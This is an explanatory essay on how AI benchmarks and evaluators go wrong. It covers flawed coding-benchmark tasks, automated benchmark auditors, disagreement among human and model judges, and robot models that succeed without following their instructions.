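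A pass on an unfair test can also be misleading. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software. Without that knowledge, an agent that had only the instruction would probably have failed.

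OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after another audit. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents with access to the code investigated the flagged tasks under a researcher's supervision, and 200 were judged broken. Engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken. These are 27.4% and 34.1% of all the public tasks, but the 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag did not get the same detailed review.

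*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post based on an audit of the whole benchmark, reports that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable. OpenAI's totals may be higher largely because they include tasks whose main fault is that incomplete work can pass. Those tasks are solvable, and leaving them out reduces OpenAI's figures to about 23% for the agents and 25% for the engineers.

In its February audit, OpenAI called a test "wide" if it checked for something the description omits, and in July it called the same fault an underspecified prompt. Either name is fair, because the fault is a mismatch between the test and the description. For the function with three bugs, a maintainer could delete the extra tests or mention the other two bugs in the description. These repairs produce different tasks, and the mismatch doesn't show which one the author wanted.

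### Automated auditors

Automated auditing systems check for the same mismatch on a larger scale. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) use a language model to check, among other things, whether someone could work out from each task's prompt alone what it takes to pass. In their example, the instruction is to "sort the records", but the test accepts only descending order by a field not named in the prompt, so someone could sort the records in another reasonable way and fail. Yao and colleagues' rule for TestJack instead counts how many models skip an unstated requirement.

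Wang and colleagues ran their system on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and found major issues, which are supposed to make a task unsolvable, in 25.7% of them. When reviewers checked 56 of the major issues by hand, they fully confirmed 73% and at least partly confirmed 91%. The system is therefore good at finding tasks that deserve a closer look, but a flag alone isn't enough reason to drop a task.

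In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) cross-check four parts of a task: the instruction, the reference solution, the checker and the software environment. One task they examined asks for a list of drugs in SMILES, a notation that describes a molecule's structure as a string of characters. The checker looks for drug names such as "Foscarnet", so it fails an agent that follows the instruction. Human reviewers missed this defect in several rounds of review. The benchmark's creators later confirmed it and 11 others.

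Tu and colleagues think many such errors come from *solution fixation*, in which authors with their own solution in mind forget that some of their choices aren't obvious to others. This would also explain why a reference solution is a poor test of a checker, since the same person's assumptions often shape both.

### When the auditor's reading is contested

Auditors also have to interpret the instruction. Song and colleagues rely on a person who reads the instruction and looks at the scene. The engineers who audited SWE-bench Pro saw the hidden tests and the reference solution as well as the prompt before they made their judgments. This lets them find a mismatch quickly, but it makes it harder to judge what someone would have understood from the prompt alone. The people who checked LogicIFEval's descriptions had the same difficulty. To avoid this, an auditor could give some engineers only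 the prompt and the code and ask them what they would build.

Having a model audit the success test still requires interpretation. In Terminal-Bench 3, a panel of model judges agreed with hand-assigned labels on 41 of 53 contested runs. Language models that apply a rubric have the same problem, but an auditor's mistake can change the verdict on every run of a task.

Many of the defects described above don't depend on a contested reading. Nobody would say that a mouse 21 cm above a stand is on it, or that a list of SMILES strings should contain drug names. RoboDojo rejects the digit 8 after a half turn, although it looks the same. A judge can correct these errors and rescore the runs, whichever interpreter the test uses.

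Published audits tend to select clear cases. Song and colleagues counted a defect only if the error was clear from the images, and Wang and colleagues excluded benchmarks with inherently subjective scoring. Their figures are therefore better evidence about mistakes in checkers than about reasonable disagreements over what an instruction means.

Two audits criticize the checker for the RoboTwin 2.0 task "adjust bottle" for opposite reasons. Song and colleagues say that it should test the bottle's orientation and doesn't. They also cite an earlier manual audit that criticized it for requiring a specific orientation that the instruction doesn't mention. The two audits may have examined different versions of the code or meant different things by "orientation", and someone could settle that by reading the code. But they also seem to disagree about what the instruction requires. *MM-ACT* (2025),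 a paper on training robots, describes the task as picking up the bottle and placing it upright. On that reading, a checker that passes a bottle lying on its side is missing a condition. If "adjust" only means moving the bottle to a new position, the same checker is correct, and adding a test for orientation would create false fails.

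## Handling disagreement among evaluators

Evaluators can score an agent's runs differently for several reasons, as the auditors of "adjust bottle" did, and a judge has to know which reason applies before choosing a remedy.

### Four causes of a disputed verdict

Suppose a user tells an agent, "Send Priya a short summary of the last three reports." The agent emails her 180 words about the three newest reports. One evaluator passes the run, and four others fail it:

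- Ana misread the address and thought the email went to someone else.
- Ben saw only the agent's closing message, which didn't mention the email, so he assumed it had sent nothing.
- Chloe thinks 180 words is too long for a short summary.
- Dev takes "last" to mean lowest in the list, so he thinks the agent summarized the wrong reports.

A spreadsheet of results would show four identical fails. But Ana was careless and Ben lacked evidence, so both are wrong whatever the instruction means. Chloe applies a stricter threshold for a vague term and Dev reads the instruction differently, so either of them could be right.

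To find careless mistakes, the judge can ask evaluators to rate the same run again later without showing them their earlier verdicts. An evaluator who missed a detail the first time will probably notice it the second time. Language models acting as evaluators need this check too. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) found in *Rating Roulette* that language models gave inconsistent scores when they rated the same work repeatedly, and that in the worst case the scores were almost arbitrary. But a changed verdict isn't always due to carelessness, since an evaluator who finds both verdicts reasonable may choose a different one each time. Evaluators can also give the same wrong verdict twice, for example if their word counter always includes the email signature.

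Disagreement caused by missing evidence is easier to resolve. The judge can show everyone the sent folder and see whether Ben changes his mind. In Dong and colleagues' audit, screenshots changed some of the models' verdicts.

The judge can separate Chloe's objection from Dev's by asking the evaluators what they took the words to mean, preferably before they see the outcome. Dev will describe a different order from the others. Chloe will describe the same task as the evaluator who passed the run, so the judge can show the two of them summaries of 50, 100, 150 and 200 words and ask which are short. If they agree about which summaries are shorter but stop calling them short at different lengths, they disagree only about how long a short summary can be.

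The judge can confirm this by specifying what a term means and asking for new verdicts. If the judge says "last" means newest by date, Dev should pass the run and Chloe should still fail it. If the judge then says "short" means at most 200 words, Chloe should pass it too. It's better to settle one term at a time, because settling both at once wouldn't show which one caused each fail.

Ambiguity and missing evidence can overlap as causes of disagreement. In *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Wallach and colleagues (2024) describe raters deciding whether "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory. An American may take it as a fond name for a fan of the Green Bay Packers football team, while a Dutch rater may know the word as a slur from the Second World War. Guerdan and colleagues call the task ambiguous because it doesn't give enough information to settle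 the interpretation. One could also call this missing evidence, since the raters might all agree if they knew that William and the speaker were from Wisconsin.

### Forced choices and response sets

Some raters will know both uses of "Cheesehead" and think either answer is reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this *rating indeterminacy*. Unlike ordinary disagreement, it can arise within one person who is applying the criteria properly.

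Most evaluations use a *forced choice*, in which each rater must pick one rating. This hides any other ratings the rater finds reasonable. The alternative is to ask for a *response set*, which contains every rating the rater finds reasonable.

Suppose 100 raters judge the 180-word summary. Forty think only a pass is reasonable, 30 think only a fail is, and 30 think either is. A forced choice makes the last 30 pick a side. If they split evenly, the totals are 55 passes and 45 fails. If they all default to a fail, the totals are 40 passes and 60 fails. The table shows four ways of combining the ratings in each case.

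| Method | Undecided raters split evenly | Undecided raters all choose fail |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice, most common rating | Pass | Fail |
| Forced choice, share choosing each rating | 55% pass, 45% fail | 40% pass, 60% fail |
| Response sets, every rating that at least half include | Pass and fail | Pass and fail |
| Response sets, share including each rating | 70% pass, 60% fail | 70% pass, 60% fail |

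The raters' opinions are the same in both columns, but the forced-choice majority reverses. The response sets don't change, and their shares add up to more than 100% because the 30 undecided raters count towards both ratings.

A judge who has only the totals of 40 and 60 can't tell how many raters were undecided. There might have been 30, all of whom chose fail, or none. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, under their model of how raters choose, one can recover the response sets from forced choices only if the task is *fully specified*, meaning that every possible response set has its own option. For pass and fail, it would be enough to add a third option, "either", and tell raters to use it whenever both verdicts are reasonable.

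### How forced choice can select the wrong judge model

Developers often want to replace human raters with a language model, and they usually choose the model whose ratings best match people's. Suppose the 100 people fail a run when in doubt. Model X, sampled many times, gives the same response sets as the people but passes the run in those cases, so its forced choices are 70% pass and 30% fail. Model Y never rates both verdicts as reasonable, and its forced choices are 40% pass and 60% fail. Y's forced choices therefore match the people's perfectly, while X looks far too lenient.

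Suppose a company accepts a run if at least half of people consider "pass" a reasonable judgment. The share is 70% in people's response sets, so the company should accept the run. Model X also estimates 70%, but model Y estimates 40%, which would lead the company to reject it. The forced-choice comparison would have selected Y, the worse model for this purpose.

Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models as judges on eleven rating tasks, which covered properties such as fluency, factual consistency and toxicity. They measured each model's agreement with people in several ways and chose the best model by each measure. They then checked how well the chosen models decided which outputs to block and estimated how many outputs had a given property. Models chosen using forced-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse than models chosen using response sets.

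In a toxicity example from a preprint of the paper, which covered eight of the models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed best with people's forced choices and Mistral Small came second to last. When the models were compared using response sets, Mistral Small came first, and Claude's decisions were 30% less consistent with people's.

However, the human response sets in these comparisons are partly hypothetical. The existing datasets recorded only people's forced choices, so the researchers had to assume how often a rater who chose the negative rating would also have accepted the positive one. They write this probability as

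$$\beta = P(\text{positive rating in the response set} \mid \text{negative rating chosen}).$$

The researchers estimated $\beta$ for each model by asking it for both kinds of rating, ten times per item. On one fluency task, the estimates ran from 0.1 to 0.53, so the models differed greatly in how they settled on one rating when unsure. The researchers then tried values of $\beta$ for people across the range they had found in the models. Forced choice does much less damage if people are rarely undecided. The best forced-choice method, which compares the full shares instead of the most common ratings, did nearly as well as response sets until $\beta$ for people reached about 0.2 or 0.3.

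The 31% is therefore the largest loss found under assumptions about people that may not hold for a given task. The underlying problem doesn't depend on those assumptions, since X and Y would mislead a developer in the same way. A developer also doesn't need to collect every rating again. In the experiments, 100 items with both kinds of rating were enough to correct the remaining forced choices almost as well as complete response sets would have.

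Response sets, in which raters list every rating they consider reasonable, take more effort than single ratings. A rater who wants to avoid the work can say that everything is reasonable. Response sets also don't show why a rating is reasonable. If an evaluator says that both pass and fail are reasonable for an agent that archived the three newest reports, the judge should ask which reading goes with each verdict. Otherwise the judge can't use the answers to score the run under either reading.

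### What one set of verdicts can achieve

Suppose the judge finds two defensible readings, A and B, that give opposite verdicts on a share $D$ of the cases. The judge doesn't know which is right but must pass or fail each case. Let $e_A$ be the share of the judge's verdicts that are wrong if A is right, and $e_B$ the share that are wrong if B is right.

On any case where the readings disagree, the judge's verdict matches one of them and contradicts the other. Each such case therefore adds to either $e_A$ or $e_B$. Adding up all these cases gives

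$$e_A + e_B \ge D, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \max(e_A, e_B) \ge \frac{D}{2}.$$

The two error rates sum to at least $D$, so at least one of them is $D/2$ or more. The sum equals $D$ if the judge makes no mistakes on the cases where A and B agree.

For example, an agent told to archive the last three reports in each of 100 folders archives the three newest. In 70 folders, these are also the three lowest in the list. All 100 runs pass if "last" means newest, but only 70 pass if it means lowest, so $D$ is 0.3. A judge who passes every run makes no errors under the first reading and 30 under the second. A judge who passes half of the 30 disputed runs makes 15 errors under each reading and reports a success rate of 85%, which is wrong under both.

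Splitting the disputed runs minimizes the number of errors in the worst case, but it guarantees 15 errors. A judge who asks the user what "last" meant can avoid all of them. The limit applies only to a judge who doesn't know which meaning the user intended and can give only one verdict per run.

The judge's minimum error rate under the reading it fits worst is higher when the readings give more distinct scores. If three readings give three different scores on a share $D$ of the cases, any score contradicts at least two of them, so the judge must be wrong on at least $2D/3$ of all cases under at least one reading.

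### NL-PAC and why more labels may not help

*NL-PAC* (Anahtarci, 2026) proves a related limit for a program that learns from labels produced by a language model. One example is an instruction to label comments as toxic or safe, with no mention of sarcasm. The comment "That was a brilliant move, genius" is toxic if sarcastic attacks count, but safe if only literal insults do.

Instead of starting with written readings, he uses the model's own uncertainty. A label $y$ is *admissible* for an input $x$ if the model gives it at least some minimum probability $\tau$, which is below one half. The set of admissible labels and the share of inputs that have more than one are

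$$A_\tau(x) = \{\,y : \pi(y \mid x) \ge \tau\,\}, \qquad D^\star_\tau = P\big(|A_\tau(X)| \ge 2\big).$$

$\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model gives to the label. If $\tau$ is 0.3, a comment that the model labels toxic with probability 0.6 and safe with probability 0.4 counts towards $D^\star_\tau$, but one with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 doesn't. Any program that learns from the labels has an error rate of at least $D^\star_\tau/2$ for some target that fits the admissible labels.

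This result assumes that the supervision is *target-blind*, meaning that the labels would follow the same probabilities whichever target was intended. More labels then can't reduce the limit. Suppose the model usually labels sarcastic comments toxic. A million labels would show very accurately how often it does so, but their probabilities would be the same whether or not the website's owner wanted to include sarcasm. If the owner wrote "sarcasm is fine", that one message would be more useful. More labels can help if whoever supplies them knows what the owner wants, because the assumption then fails.

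Anahtarci's $D^\star_\tau$ differs from the share $D$ of cases on which two people's readings conflict. A model's confidence may be low for reasons unrelated to how a comment is read, and it may be high for a comment that people read in two ways. His targets can also combine the admissible labels in any way, so one target might count a sarcastic comment as toxic and a nearly identical one as safe, which hardly anyone would mean by "toxic". Anahtarci gives a condition for applying the limit to coherent readings, but the two readings he tried failed an important part of it on held-out inputs.

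The experiment was also small, using Qwen 2.5-3B, a model with about three billion parameters. Anahtarci could show that the limit was above zero for one prompt but not for a paraphrase of it, where the certified value was zero, as it was for prompts that stated an exact rule. The paraphrase may have removed an ambiguity, or the model may have been reacting to details of the first wording that wouldn't matter to a person. A judge who wants to know how much two particular readings conflict would do better to write them down and score a sample of runs under both.

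### When model judges agree on one reading

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) compared 26 language models with three qualified examiners for the Thai bar exam. Each graded the same 15 essay answers, five for each of three questions, without seeing the others' scores. For each answer, they all received the same question, official grading rules and model answer.

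The examiners disagreed sharply about three answers to a question on company law. In each, the candidate reached the right conclusion but didn't cite the section of the law that decided the matter. The grading rules give a correct conclusion 0 to 1 points if the reasoning is unusable and 7 to 8 if it is good, but they don't specify how to score this omission. The table shows the scores from the examiners and from the three models that the researchers studied most closely.

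| Answer | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Claude 4.6 Opus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |

The examiners disagreed about how serious the omission was. They had the same materials, and according to the researchers all six graders noticed the omission, so missing evidence doesn't explain the difference. Harsh marking by Examiner A doesn't fully explain it either, since A averaged 5.5 on the other 12 answers, compared with 6.3 for B and 6.1 for C. One could test whether the disagreement about seriousness explains the difference by asking the examiners to regrade the answers twice, first under a rule that the omission makes the reasoning unusable and then under a rule that it doesn't.

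Across all 15 answers, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.36 for the examiners and 0.77 for the three models. This statistic measures agreement among raters, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Without the three disputed answers, the figures are 0.73 and 0.79. The models therefore appear more consistent almost entirely because they did not disagree over the citation the way the examiners did.

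Of the 26 models, 22 gave the disputed answers an average of at least 5, and three averaged between 3 and 5. GPT-5.4 Nano averaged 2.33, but even it didn't consistently score them as low as A did. Akarajaradwong and colleagues conclude that the models converged on the majority reading and missed the minority one. For these answers, it is well supported that the models missed the minority reading, but less certain that they converged on the majority one, because neither B nor C gave any of these answers less than 6. The three models in the table rated answer 1 "acceptable", which falls between A's "unusable" and B and C's "good". Some models' scores may reflect a compromise between the two readings instead of B and C's reading.

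The evidence is also thin, since it comes from three answers to one question and only one examiner dissented. Still, the study is an example of many capable models agreeing with each other while a qualified examiner defends a different reading.

The researchers point out that developers usually pick the model judge that agrees best with a panel of people, which would favor B and C's reading over A's. This practice could leave a benchmark with only the majority's reading, but it doesn't explain why these 26 models agreed, because the researchers hadn't selected them that way. Similar training may be part of the reason, in which case the models' agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 26 independent readers would be.

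*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes a broader danger, *ambiguity collapse*, in which a language model settles on one of several legitimate interpretations of a term and bypasses the ways people would normally debate and justify the choice. In 2023, for instance, an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to screen its library for books that depict "sex acts", which state law prohibited. Librarians might have argued about whether a passing mention counts as a depiction, and parents could have challenged their decision, but a yes or no from ChatGPT skips that debate.

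Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that people also settle ambiguous terms and that models often have to choose an interpretation to be useful. They think models deserve special concern because so many people consult them, and those people tend to treat the answers as final and have no formal way to appeal. They also warn of a "monoculture" in which different models resolve a term the same way. Their paper is a conceptual argument with examples, so it doesn't show how often this happens, but the Thai results are at least consistent with it.

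Several model judges in a benchmark can therefore agree closely on the wrong reading. If the Bar Council meant its rules to penalize a missing citation heavily, A was right, and two examiners and most of the models were wrong. If the standard is what a reasonable reader would understand, the majority's view is better evidence, although a judge would want to hear from more than three examiners.

### Combining the verdicts

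The most common way to settle a disagreement is a majority vote, which works well against careless mistakes. If three evaluators each make a mistake on 10% of runs, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be wrong on only 2.8%. But if two evaluators take "last" to mean newest and one takes it to mean lowest, the vote discards the minority's reading whether or not it was right. If the evaluators change from run to run, the majority's reading may change too, so the verdicts may not follow any single interpretation.

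Averaging scores can be worse. The three examiners gave the first disputed essay 1, 7 and 8. The average of 5.3 would put its reasoning in the "acceptable" category, which none of them chose.

The result of a vote also depends on who is on the panel. Akarajaradwong and colleagues cite an experiment at the 2014 NeurIPS conference, in which two independent committees reviewed the same 166 papers. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

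In *adjudication*, a senior evaluator reviews the disputed runs, or the evaluators discuss them until they agree. This is the best way to deal with missing evidence, because someone can show an evaluator what they missed, such as an email in the sent folder. But the adjudicator's reading becomes the standard, often without anyone writing it down. A persuasive colleague can also talk a dissenter out of a reasonable view. And if the adjudicator reviews only disputed runs, nobody will catch a mistake that all the evaluators made.

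A *stipulated reading* is a single interpretation of the instruction, given to every evaluator in advance. This is usually the right choice if someone has the authority to decide what the instruction means, such as the user who wrote it. It makes verdicts easier to reproduce and to compare across agents, but it removes evidence of how people would naturally have understood the words. Akarajaradwong and colleagues chose not to calibrate their examiners with each other because doing so would have erased the differences they wanted to study.

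A precise stipulation can also be a bad one. Guerdan and colleagues imagine a rule that labels a comment derogatory if it contains a word from a fixed list. Everyone could apply this rule the same way, but a badly chosen list would give misleading results.

Finally, the judge can *report the distribution*, for example by saying that 60% of evaluators passed a run. This preserves the minority view and leaves each user to decide whether to accept the run. A hospital might reject any run that a substantial minority fails, while someone sorting holiday photos might accept it. The judge needs enough evaluators for the percentages to be reliable, and a percentage alone doesn't show why evaluators disagreed. The other 40% might have misread the address, or they might all share Dev's reading. The report is more informative if the judge corrects the mistakes first and then gives the verdicts separately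 for each reading.

Someone who has only majority verdicts can still estimate a range for how many of a model judge's verdicts are reasonable. Suppose the model matches the majority on 70 of 100 runs, and a check of a sample suggests that either verdict is reasonable on about 20 of the 100. If the majority verdicts are all reasonable, then between 70 and about 90 of the model's verdicts are too, depending on how many of those 20 runs are among the 30 mismatches. Guerdan and colleagues show that finding out which items are indeterminate can narrow such a range. For example, if either verdict is reasonable on eight of the 30 mismatches, 78 of the model's verdicts are reasonable.

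## Varying the starting state and the instruction

An agent that archives the three newest reports may have followed the instruction, or it may do the same to every folder regardless of the instruction. Flint's definition suggests disturbing the agent's circumstances to see whether it still reaches its target. When the target comes from an instruction, the judge can change the wording as well as the folder, which makes three tests possible.

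In a *state test*, the judge changes the starting state and keeps the instruction, for example by renaming the reports or adding some older ones. In a *rewording test*, the judge rewords the instruction without changing its meaning. In both tests, an agent that follows the instruction should reach the same target set. In a *meaning test*, the judge asks for something else, such as the three oldest reports, and the agent should reach a different target set.

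The table shows what each test predicts for three agents told to archive the three newest reports.

| Test | Follows the instruction | Always archives the three newest files | Has memorized file names for each instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Reaches the same target | Reaches the same target | Looks for the old file names |
| Rewording | Reaches the same target | Reaches the same target | May not recognize the new words |
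| Meaning | Reaches the new target | Archives the newest files anyway | Reaches the new target if it has memorized it |

"The same target" means the same description under the chosen reading. If the judge adds a newer report, the agent should archive it instead of the oldest of the original three.

An agent that always archives the newest files passes every test that changes only the starting state, however many folders the judge tries, because its habit happens to match the instruction. The judge can find out that the agent isn't using the instruction's words only by changing the instruction.

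### Robots that succeed without instructions

This problem is common in robotics. A *vision-language-action model* takes camera images and an instruction and outputs movements for a robot. Developers often test these models on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) removed the instructions from LIBERO and retested three models. OpenVLA-OFT's average success rate fell from 97.1% to 69.1%, and pi-0.5's from 96.9% to 51.7%, so both still succeeded more than half the time without instructions. The success rate of pi-0, an older model, fell from 94.2% to 18.5%.

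*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) reports that a robot given the instruction "xxx" made almost the same movements as when told to put the salad dressing in the basket. In *LangForce* (2026), a model trained without instructions succeeded on 44.6% of runs across 24 kitchen tasks, compared with 47.8% for one trained with them.

*APT* (2026) gives a mathematical reason. Suppose the scene $v$ nearly determines the instruction $\ell$, so that the remaining uncertainty $H(\ell \mid v)$ is at most some small $\epsilon$. Let $\mathcal{L}_{\text{VLA}}$ be the lowest training error a model can reach using both the scene and the instruction, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{VA}}$ the lowest it can reach using the scene alone. Then

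$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{VLA}} \le \mathcal{L}_{\text{VA}} \le \mathcal{L}_{\text{VLA}} + \epsilon.$$

If every kitchen with salad dressing on the counter comes with the same instruction, a model can ignore the instruction and do almost as well in training. It will also do well on any test that uses the same pairings.

For the meaning test, Fang and colleagues gave the robots new instructions that were possible to carry out in the same scenes. On average, OpenVLA-OFT completed the new task in 0.4% of runs and the scene's old training task in 78.6%. For pi-0.5, the figures were 13.2% and 60.9%. The high rate of completing the old tasks shows that habit was a large part of the problem. Low scores on the new tasks alone could have reflected a lack of skill. When the researchers removed the old task's object from one group of scenes, average success on the new instructions rose from 20% to 40%.

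### Why a meaning test also needs a state test

A robot can respond to a change of instruction without following the new instruction. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded where the gripper first closed for six robot models. To vary the starting state, they swapped the positions of the requested object and another object. Five of the models went almost every time to the place where the requested object had been during training. The sixth, pi-0.5, usually did too, but reached the moved object in 42 of 200 runs.

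The researchers then kept the scene the same and asked for a different object. OpenVLA-OFT and two other models still went to the place that the scene's original task required, which Zhang and colleagues call a *scene shortcut*. But pi-0, a variant called pi-0-FAST and, in most runs, pi-0.5 went to where the newly requested object had been in training, even though it was no longer there. This is an *instruction shortcut*, because the model uses the instruction to select a memorized place.

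These two groups failed the state test in much the same way, so the meaning test was needed to tell them apart. However, a judge who checked only whether the arm went somewhere new after the instruction changed would have wrongly concluded that pi-0 had followed it.

A robot can also use both an object's current position and a memorized one. Zhang and colleagues blocked the instruction's direct influence on pi-0.5's movements, leaving only its influence on how the model processed the image. By a stricter count than before, the robot then reached the moved object in 64 of 200 runs, up from 29. When they instead blocked the instruction's influence through the image, the robot never reached the object. The model was evidently using the object's current position, but it usually followed a memorized position instead.

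### RoboFollow's scene entropy

Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFollow*, built a benchmark in which the scene doesn't give the task away. They measure this with *scene entropy*, the uncertainty about the training task $T$ that remains once someone has seen the scene $S$:

$$H(T \mid S) = \sum_s w_s \sum_t q_{st}\,\log_2 \frac{1}{q_{st}}.$$

Here $w_s$ is the share of training demonstrations that use scene $s$, and $q_{st}$ is the share of those that show task $t$. If every scene has only one task, the entropy is zero. A scene with 16 equally common tasks leaves $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits of uncertainty about the task.

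RoboFollow has 75 training tasks in six starting scenes, with 16, 16, 16, 16, 7 and 4 tasks. Each task has the same number of demonstrations, so each scene counts in proportion to its number of tasks. The scene with seven tasks leaves 2.807 bits of uncertainty and the one with four leaves 2, so the entropy is

$$\frac{64 \times 4 + 7 \times 2.807 + 4 \times 2}{75} = 3.782 \text{ bits.}$$

That is about as much uncertainty as choosing among 14 equally likely tasks. LIBERO's four suites average 0.880 bits, less than the uncertainty of a coin toss.

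The large difference between LIBERO's suites, which is lost in the average, helps explain Fang and colleagues' results. The table combines RoboFollow's entropy figures with the success rates they measured.

| LIBERO suite | Scene entropy (bits) | OpenVLA-OFT, with instruction (%) | OpenVLA-OFT, without (%) | pi-0.5, with instruction (%) | pi-0.5, without (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0 | 97.6 | 83.2 | 98.8 | 68.2 |
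| Object | 0 | 98.4 | 98.2 | 98.2 | 56.6 |
| Long | 0.200 | 94.5 | 85.0 | 92.4 | 71.6 |
| Goal | 3.322 | 97.9 | 10.0 | 98.0 | 10.2 |

An entropy of 3.322 bits corresponds to ten equally common tasks in one scene. A robot that always did the same task would succeed 10% of the time, and both models had almost exactly that success rate without instructions.

High scene entropy forces a robot to use the instruction, but not to understand it. A robot could treat 16 sentences as arbitrary labels and memorize one movement for each. Calculating the entropy also requires a judgment about meaning, because someone must decide which instructions count as separate tasks. Guo and colleagues, for example, give paraphrases a single label.

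### RoboFollow's four levels

RoboFollow tests each robot at four levels. In one example, the training instruction is to pick up the block to the right of the red ball.

- **L0:** The scene and the instruction are both familiar from training.
- **L1:** The instruction stays the same, but the red and green balls swap places, so a different block is now to the right of the red ball.
- **L2:** The scene stays the same, but the instruction is a new combination of familiar words, "the block to the left of the red cylinder".
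- **L3:** The scene and the instruction both change.

L1 is a state test. L0 is a meaning test, because a robot has to tell apart the instructions that share a scene, but it is a limited one, because the robot has seen all of those instructions before.

L2 is harder to classify. The block to the left of the red cylinder is the same one that was to the right of the red ball, so the target set hasn't changed. But the two phrases differ in meaning and would refer to different blocks if someone moved the cylinder. In another example, the instruction changes from avoiding the red slab to passing over the green one. These are equivalent only under the benchmark's convention that the routes come in pairs. Without it, a robot that went around both slabs would satisfy the original instruction but not the new one.

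Guo and colleagues score each run in stages. The *intent score* measures whether the robot goes for the correct object, route or other target, and the *execution score* measures whether it physically completes each step. A robot that reaches for the correct block and drops it gets credit for intent. A fifth of the score depends on how the robot finishes, including whether it avoids unrelated actions afterwards. The tests use only movements from the robots' training, to reduce the chance that an unfamiliar movement causes a failure.

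The table gives intent scores for pi-0.5 and pi-0 on two kinds of scene, with a control in which pi-0.5 received an empty instruction.

| Scene | Model | L0 | L1 | L2 | L3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | pi-0.5 | 99.1 | 45.5 | 58.0 | 44.9 |
| Spatial relations | pi-0 | 98.2 | 0.0 | 4.1 | 15.7 |
| Spatial relations | pi-0.5, empty instruction | 16.0 | 0.5 | 16.6 | 17.4 |
| Object properties | pi-0.5 | 100.0 | 77.5 | 32.4 | 34.2 |
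| Object properties | pi-0 | 95.6 | 77.5 | 36.3 | 35.2 |
| Object properties | pi-0.5, empty instruction | 16.6 | 18.5 | 23.1 | 19.3 |

On spatial relations, swapping the objects cut pi-0.5's intent score from 99.1 to 45.5 and pi-0's from 98.2 to 0. Pi-0.5's execution score at L1 was 43.8, close to its intent score, so its main problem was choosing the wrong block rather than handling blocks clumsily.

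In the empty-instruction control, pi-0.5 completed 6.3% of the familiar spatial tasks, about what a robot would get by always doing the same one of the 16. This shows that pi-0.5 had been using the words at L0, so the drop at L1 is unlikely to be because it ignored language. A better explanation is that it had partly learned to connect each sentence with a place, an instruction shortcut like the one Zhang and colleagues found.

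The control also gives a baseline for the other levels. In the object-properties scene, the instruction raised pi-0.5's intent score by 83 points at L0 but by only nine at L2, so it helped the model much less in new combinations. This comparison is approximate because an empty instruction is unfamiliar to the model and may confuse it as well as withhold information.

"Intent" here refers to what the robot's movements seem to be directed at. A robot might correctly identify a block and still head for the wrong place because of a fault in how it plans movements. Guo and colleagues found a similar gap with Qwen3-VL, a language model that correctly answered 19 of 20 questions about the object-properties scene. The robot model built on it had an intent score of only 6.3 at L1. Asking a model what an instruction refers to can therefore be a misleading guide to what a robot using that model will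 do.

More training of the same kind didn't close these gaps. In a separate experiment on object properties, doubling the demonstrations per task from 25 to 50 improved pi-0.5's score at every level, but the gap between L0 and L2 grew slightly, from 54.9 to 55.8 points. Training with five phrasings of each instruction instead of one raised the L3 score from 41.5 to 53.0 but barely changed the L2 score.

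All these results come from models that Guo and colleagues fine-tuned on a few fixed layouts. They didn't test whether training on more varied layouts would help. In a small trial, a real robot succeeded in 20 of 40 runs with training instructions and 6 of 40 with new ones. The two sets contained different tasks, so some of the difference may be due to difficulty.

### VagueBench and the meaning of a rewording

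A rewording test is valid only if the two instructions mean the same thing, so someone has to check that they do. In *VAGUEBENCH*, Qu, Fu and colleagues (2026) shortened instructions for simulated household robots by removing details they considered unnecessary. Three annotators independently compared each original with its shortened version, and the researchers kept a pair only if all three agreed that the task was the same and the short version was still clear. This left 1,303 pairs.

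Qu and colleagues found that shortening the instructions reduced success for all four models and both agent designs they tested, by about eight percentage points on average. GPT-4o's success rate fell from 49.1% to 39.5%. They conclude that the agents depend on wording that isn't essential to the task.

Some of their rewordings do change the target set, though. One original instruction tells the robot to put a cup on the counter beside the microwave, and the short version leaves out the counter. If the microwave is on a shelf, a cup beside it on the shelf satisfies only the short version. Another changes heating bread with the microwave to heating the bread, which a toaster would also do. Qu and colleagues themselves say that relaxing a constraint enlarges the set of feasible solutions. If $i$ is the original instruction and $i'$ the short one, then in these cases

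$$T_r(i,c) \subset T_r(i',c).$$

If a reworded instruction allows more than the original but the checker still applies the original requirements, it will fail an agent that does something only the new wording allows. The judge will then mistake a difference in meaning for sensitivity to wording.

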